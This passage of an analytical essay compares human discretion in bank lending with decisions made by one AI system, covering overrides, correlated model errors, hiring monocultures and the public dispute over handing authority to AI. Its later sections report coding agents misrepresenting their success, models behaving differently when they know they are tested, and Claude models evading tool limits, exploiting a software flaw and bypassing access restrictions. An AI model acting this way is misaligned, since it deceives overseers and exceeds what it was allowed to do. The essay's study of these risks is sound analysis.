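In *Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions*, a later version of the work, Steffen, Puri and Rocholl (2012) find that the officers relied mainly on soft information for customers without a credit history, such as young people, and mainly on hard information, such as heavy use of a credit line, for customers with one. A better model could learn to use the credit line data, and the bank would then need fewer overrides for customers with a history. It would be harder for a model to replace what officers knew about customers without one.

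### What a human check needs

A person can have useful information that a model lacks and still make the model's decisions worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model classifies 900 of 1,000 applicants correctly, an officer classifies 800 correctly, and their errors are independent. Their classifications differ for 260 applicants, and the model is right about 180 and the officer about 80.

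If the officer overrides the model in every disagreement, accuracy falls from 90 percent to 80. If the officer overrides it only in the 50 cases with the strongest evidence, and is right in 40 of them, accuracy rises to 93 percent. When both kinds of error cost the same, overriding helps only if the model is wrong in more than half of the decisions the officer changes. If a default costs five times as much as a good loan earns, an officer who overrides refusals has to be right more than five times out of six.

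Officers can reach these rates only with evidence the model lacks. Officers who reread the same documents tend to repeat the model's mistakes or add new ones. The suppliers with a slider improved on the model only for firms with almost no public information, and the Zhejiang officers did best when they had learned something from the borrower.

Gathering such evidence takes time. The half-hour meetings in Zhejiang are long enough for a conversation, unlike the 30 seconds that Blueacorn's reviewers had for a pandemic loan. But as the model improves, each check is less likely to find an error. If 10 percent of the model's recommendations are wrong, an officer who spends half an hour on each file will encounter one error every five hours on average. If 1 percent are wrong, it takes 50 hours. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua presents a formal model in which people pay less attention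 as the AI improves, so a person working with a very good AI may do worse than one working with a less accurate AI.

Officers also need a reason to care whether a loan is repaid. Suppliers lose money when a customer doesn't pay, and Colombian committee members' bonuses depended partly on how their loans performed. In Zhejiang, officers' favoritism seems to have cost the company less once their evaluations included loan quality. The bank that paid its New England officers by volume let them use their own judgment freely but gave them a financial reason to ignore their doubts.

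Finally, a reviewer who can't change the decision has little reason to investigate, or may find another way to get the desired result, as the European bank's officers did when they altered borrowers' figures. Giving someone authority over the decision does not have to make advice worse. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) found in a field experiment at a large European savings bank that giving a human adviser the final say over AI investment advice did not lower its quality.

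Reviewers with separate evidence can also make errors less correlated, since one officer's misjgment of a borrower doesn't necessarily affect a colleague's decision about another. But the officers all start from the same model's recommendations, and holidays and peak hours affect many of them at once. If the Zhejiang model began to underestimate the risk of a whole class of borrowers, the officers would probably approve most of those borrowers, because they rarely refuse anyone the model accepts.

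## Which lessons apply to a single AI system

A credit score turns a few recorded facts into one number, and lenders eventually find out which of their borrowers default. An AI system that decided on welfare claims, medical treatment or military targets would use far more varied information, and often nobody would learn whether a decision was right. The lessons from lending therefore apply to such a system only where the conditions behind them still hold.

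Most of the direct evidence on AI is about large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, read documents and hold conversations.

### Different models, same mistakes

Banks that used the same credit score shared its errors, but a bank could avoid some of them by building a model from its own customers' records. Buying a language model from a different company may not help as much.

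*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often both picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one benchmark, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent.

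More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Part of this may be due to the test. Accurate models mostly fail on hard questions, some of which have one especially tempting wrong answer. If the answer key has a mistake, two good models can also be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

Forecasting is closer to lending, because both involve estimating the chance of an event. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts with errors this closely correlated reduces the typical error by only about 8 percent, compared with 42 percent if the errors were independent.

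Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison may be unfair. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who always answered 50 percent on coin tosses would have perfectly correlated errors, even though 50 percent is the best possible answer. Some of the correlation therefore reflects events that nobody could have predicted. But some of it seems to be shared misjudgment, since all three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

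Overall, the problem of shared errors seems to be stronger for language models than for credit scores, because it extends across suppliers.

### Whether people copy the models' errors

A shared AI system could also make people's own errors more alike if they consult it before deciding. Spiro tested this with 179 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The site's forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but they also moved toward the actual outcomes. After adjusting for the movement toward the outcomes, Spiro found no significant influence from the models.

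The study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, so it could easily have missed a real effect. It also compared the last forecast before November 2022 with the first one after January 2023, so it provides little evidence about what happened once people were used to consulting AI. Metaculus forecasters had little reason to copy the models, since the forecasters' average squared error was about half that of the best model. A busy official who knows less about each case might defer more to a model.

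Before ChatGPT, the forecasters' errors already varied by topic in much the same way as the models' errors. Spiro infers that the models learned some human biases from their training text. The evidence is weak because it covers only five topics. If the inference is right, replacing people with AI would preserve some errors that people already shared, while removing the differences between people that had offset other errors.

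### More copies, prompts or suppliers

An organization that relies on one model could run several copies of it to get independent opinions, but a vote among them can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes. Voting removes only some of the random variation between copies, which arises because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If each copy has a 30 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority of 25 copies is right only about 2 percent of the time.

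Changing the prompt (the instructions given to the model) may not help much either. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wu and coauthors in which a model's answers lacked variety, and changing the prompts or the amount of randomness did not fix this.

Changing suppliers also makes less difference than one might hope. Other things equal, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on one benchmark, and 7 points more often on the other. Buyers can't always tell which models are similar. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to nearly every question that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a direct connection between the models.

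Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms hiring for the same job, each interviewing its top quarter of applicants. The first and last figures below follow from arithmetic, and the middle one comes from the simulation.

| How 20 firms rank applicants | Applicants whom no firm interviews |
|---|---|
| All use the same model | 75% |
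| Each uses a model chosen at random | About 20% |
| Rankings are random and unrelated | 0.3% |

Using different models helped, but the 20 firms gave applicants only about as many chances as five or six independent firms would have. Some of the applicants who got no interviews were presumably unsuitable, and 20 good recruiters working separately would also have agreed about many of them.

Variety also has a drawback if it means using worse models. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, firms with one job each to fill hired the best people when they used the newest models from several companies. They did worse with a more varied mix of older and newer models, and worst when they all used the same model.

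Voting has a similar problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Weaker models could outvote the best one, and they often agreed on the same wrong answer. Using one model to check another is also unreliable because models share mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistakes.

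Developers might do better to train several models that make different mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. Their answer depends on the source of the mistakes. Training often involves random choices, and if these choices alone cause a model to misjudge an applicant in 20 percent of training runs, three separate runs will all misjudge that applicant only 0.8 percent of the time.

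Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for "replicable" training methods, which usually produce the same model from different samples of data if the random choices stay the same. Most of such a model's avoidable mistakes must therefore come from the random choices, so training again with new ones gives the applicant something close to a fresh chance.

Retraining a model doesn't help if the data lack the relevant cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 qualified applicants belongs to an unusual group, and a developer has 1,000 records. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the records comes from that group. If none does, every model trained on those records may reject the group's members. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7 percent. Loan records have a similar gap for people whom every lender turned away, but collecting more of the same records would not fill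 it.

### When there is no second lender

A borrower whom one bank wrongly refuses can try another. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such a second chance helps job applicants when many employers use the same supplier of screening models. The study covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that measured applicants' traits, such as willingness to take risks, through online games. Its models then recommended which applicants to consider.

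Ten percent of the people who applied to four positions got no recommendation for any of them. The models turned down about 42 percent of applications on average, so if the decisions had been independent, only about 3 percent of these people would have been turned down every time. Four percent of those who applied to ten positions got no recommendation, but almost nobody would have if the decisions had been independent. One likely reason is that applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so a poor performance could count against them with several employers.

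These figures don't show that the models were wrong, since any good screener should reject someone who is unsuited to all the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues compare them with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, rejections were about as scattered as they would be if each firm had decided independently. But the experimenters had made the applications about equally appealing, so the firms had little reason to agree on which ones to reject. Separate recruiters might have agreed much more often about the real applicants in the pymetrics data.

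Interviewed by Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Bana acknowledges that the study has no causal evidence. She advises employers to let a random group of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. This is the hiring equivalent of a bank lending to people it would normally refuse.

Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models to see whether applying elsewhere would help. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. However, when the simulation limited applicants to models that had applicants in common with the models they had actually faced, they had to try 25 models to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

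A government agency that decides on benefits or visas has no competitor, so having nowhere else to apply is a more serious problem there than in lending. Hedden and Raghavan's reply about exclusion doesn't hold here, because it depends on there being a fixed number of places. If everyone who qualifies for a benefit should receive it, wrongly refusing one person doesn't make room for another. One advantage of a single decision-maker is that unqualified applicants can't try agency after agency until one approves them by mistake.

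An appeal can serve as a second chance if the reviewer's errors differ enough from the original system's. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 10 percent of qualified claimants and the reviewer has the same error rate. If their errors are independent, only 1 percent of qualified claimants lose both times. That share rises to 5.5 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and it could be close to 10 percent if the reviewer is a copy of the same system reading the same file.

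### How applicants adapt

The European bank's loan officers learned which figures to change, and pandemic fraudsters told one another which lenders to use. With a single AI system, a successful trick would work everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which gaming works best when there is only one evaluation. For example, a trick might add 10 points to an applicant's score on one system and nothing on others, while a real improvement adds 3 points on every system. If only the first system decides, the trick is worth more than the improvement. If the decision depends on the average of five systems, the trick adds only 2 points, while the improvement still adds 3.

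Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate systems don't necessarily prevent gaming, because an applicant can pick one firm and concentrate on its system. Combining many systems into one would discourage this, but only if a trick that works on one of them fails on most of the others, which may not be true of models that make the same mistakes.

A language model also gives applicants more to manipulate. Officers at the European bank could change only a few numbers, but someone writing to a language model can try any wording, and can practice first if the model is publicly available. However, a language model can compare a payslip with a bank statement and ask about discrepancies, which a simple score cannot do. None of these studies measures which effect is larger, but manipulation is probably a worse problem for a single AI system because a successful trick can be used more widely.

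### Knowledge that staff stop gathering

Stein's loan officer had less reason to learn about borrowers when headquarters could not use that knowledge. This problem may be weaker with a language model, because it can use some of the information a credit score ignores, such as an officer's notes or a conversation with the applicant.

But an AI system that can read a loan officer's note may be unable to check it. If favorable notes lead to approvals, officers who earn more for making more loans will have a reason to write them. Some information also requires a visit, so somebody would still have to count a restaurant's lunch tables, as the Colombian bank's officers did.

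Losing experienced staff could also be harder to reverse. When the Zhejiang lender brought loan officers back, it could hire experienced ones from other lenders. If every lender had automated its decisions at the same time, there would have been far fewer officers to hire. No study here measures how quickly this expertise disappears when AI takes over lending decisions.

### How soon mistakes become visible

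Lenders can count defaults, but even defaults can take two years to reveal a mistake, as they did with the car loans just below the 125 percent limit.

Clear outcomes did the most to expose lenders' mistakes, but many public, medical and military decisions don't have them. A patient who recovers after a treatment might have recovered without it. If a military system wrongly identifies someone as a threat and an attack kills them, nobody can observe what that person would have done. An agency can count successful appeals, but this misses everyone who gives up after the first refusal.

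Delays also do more harm when one system makes every decision, since a flaw can then affect every case until someone fixes it.

AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, may also give false accounts of their work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that coding agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of 8,600 real sessions. A lender, by contrast, doesn't rely on its credit model to learn whether a borrower has defaulted.

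### Testing and repairing one system

An AI system is easier to test before use than a group of employees. An agency can run thousands of cases through it, change one fact at a time, and see which decisions change. A loan officer who saw the same file repeatedly would soon notice. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on a single algorithm.

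But a test applied only to averages can miss a problem. When Bommasani and colleagues combined all the positions in the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white ones. Those rates passed a common American test for discrimination, under which each group's rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. When the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants.

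AI models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled situations such as warnings and restrictions in both settings. All six did worse in the safety tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially.

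Anthropic's tests have a related problem, because a model's awareness of being tested can change what it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the company's finding that this awareness shaped a choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model look safer or less safe. Anthropic itself warns in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. A credit-scoring formula doesn't have this problem, because it gives the same result whether or not anyone is testing it.

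After someone finds a flaw in an AI system, one repair can correct every later decision, which is much faster than retraining thousands of employees. A bad repair spreads just as quickly, so the new version needs testing too. Even good tests can't cover conditions nobody anticipated, such as the pandemic in Khoei's study of car loans.

### When the system can act

A credit score can only contribute to a bad loan, but an AI agent can use websites and run software, so its mistakes can extend beyond the decision it was supposed to make.

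Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic reported that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

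In the lending cases, the model applied the rules and people found ways around them, but an AI agent can do both. For example, an agent that processes loan applications might change an entry to get past an error message, much as the European bank's officers did to get past a rejection. If thousands of copies handled the error the same way, they could corrupt many records before anyone noticed. The Anthropic report describes agents working around restrictions, but not in lending.

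### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should give decision-making power to AI systems far more capable than they are. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. Supporters argue that if AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse to give it that authority. They similarly argue that self-driving cars should replace most human driving once statistics show that the cars are safer.

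Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. The article included his view that people should stay in charge in many other cases, even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

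Critics told Axios that handing over some decisions could lead people to give up their free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a Newsweek article (Castro, 2026), reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He argued that Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control without substantially changing what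 they build. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

Castro suggests that the leaders may disagree less than their rhetoric implies. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, had argued in October that many in the industry expect AI to take control because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

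The evidence from lending somewhat supports Amodei's distinction. Society can count car crashes, as lenders count defaults, so it can learn whether a machine drives better on average. It would still need to check whether the machine's failures happen together. There is no comparable count of mistakes in governing a country, and people disagree about what a good result would be.

In practice, it can be hard to separate a task from a policy decision. A lender's cut-off determines how many reliable borrowers the lender will refuse in order to avoid one default, even though it looks like a technical setting. A welfare agency that uses AI to process claims faces a similar choice between wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. If the agency lets the AI system make that choice too, it has delegated part of its policy as well as the claims processing.
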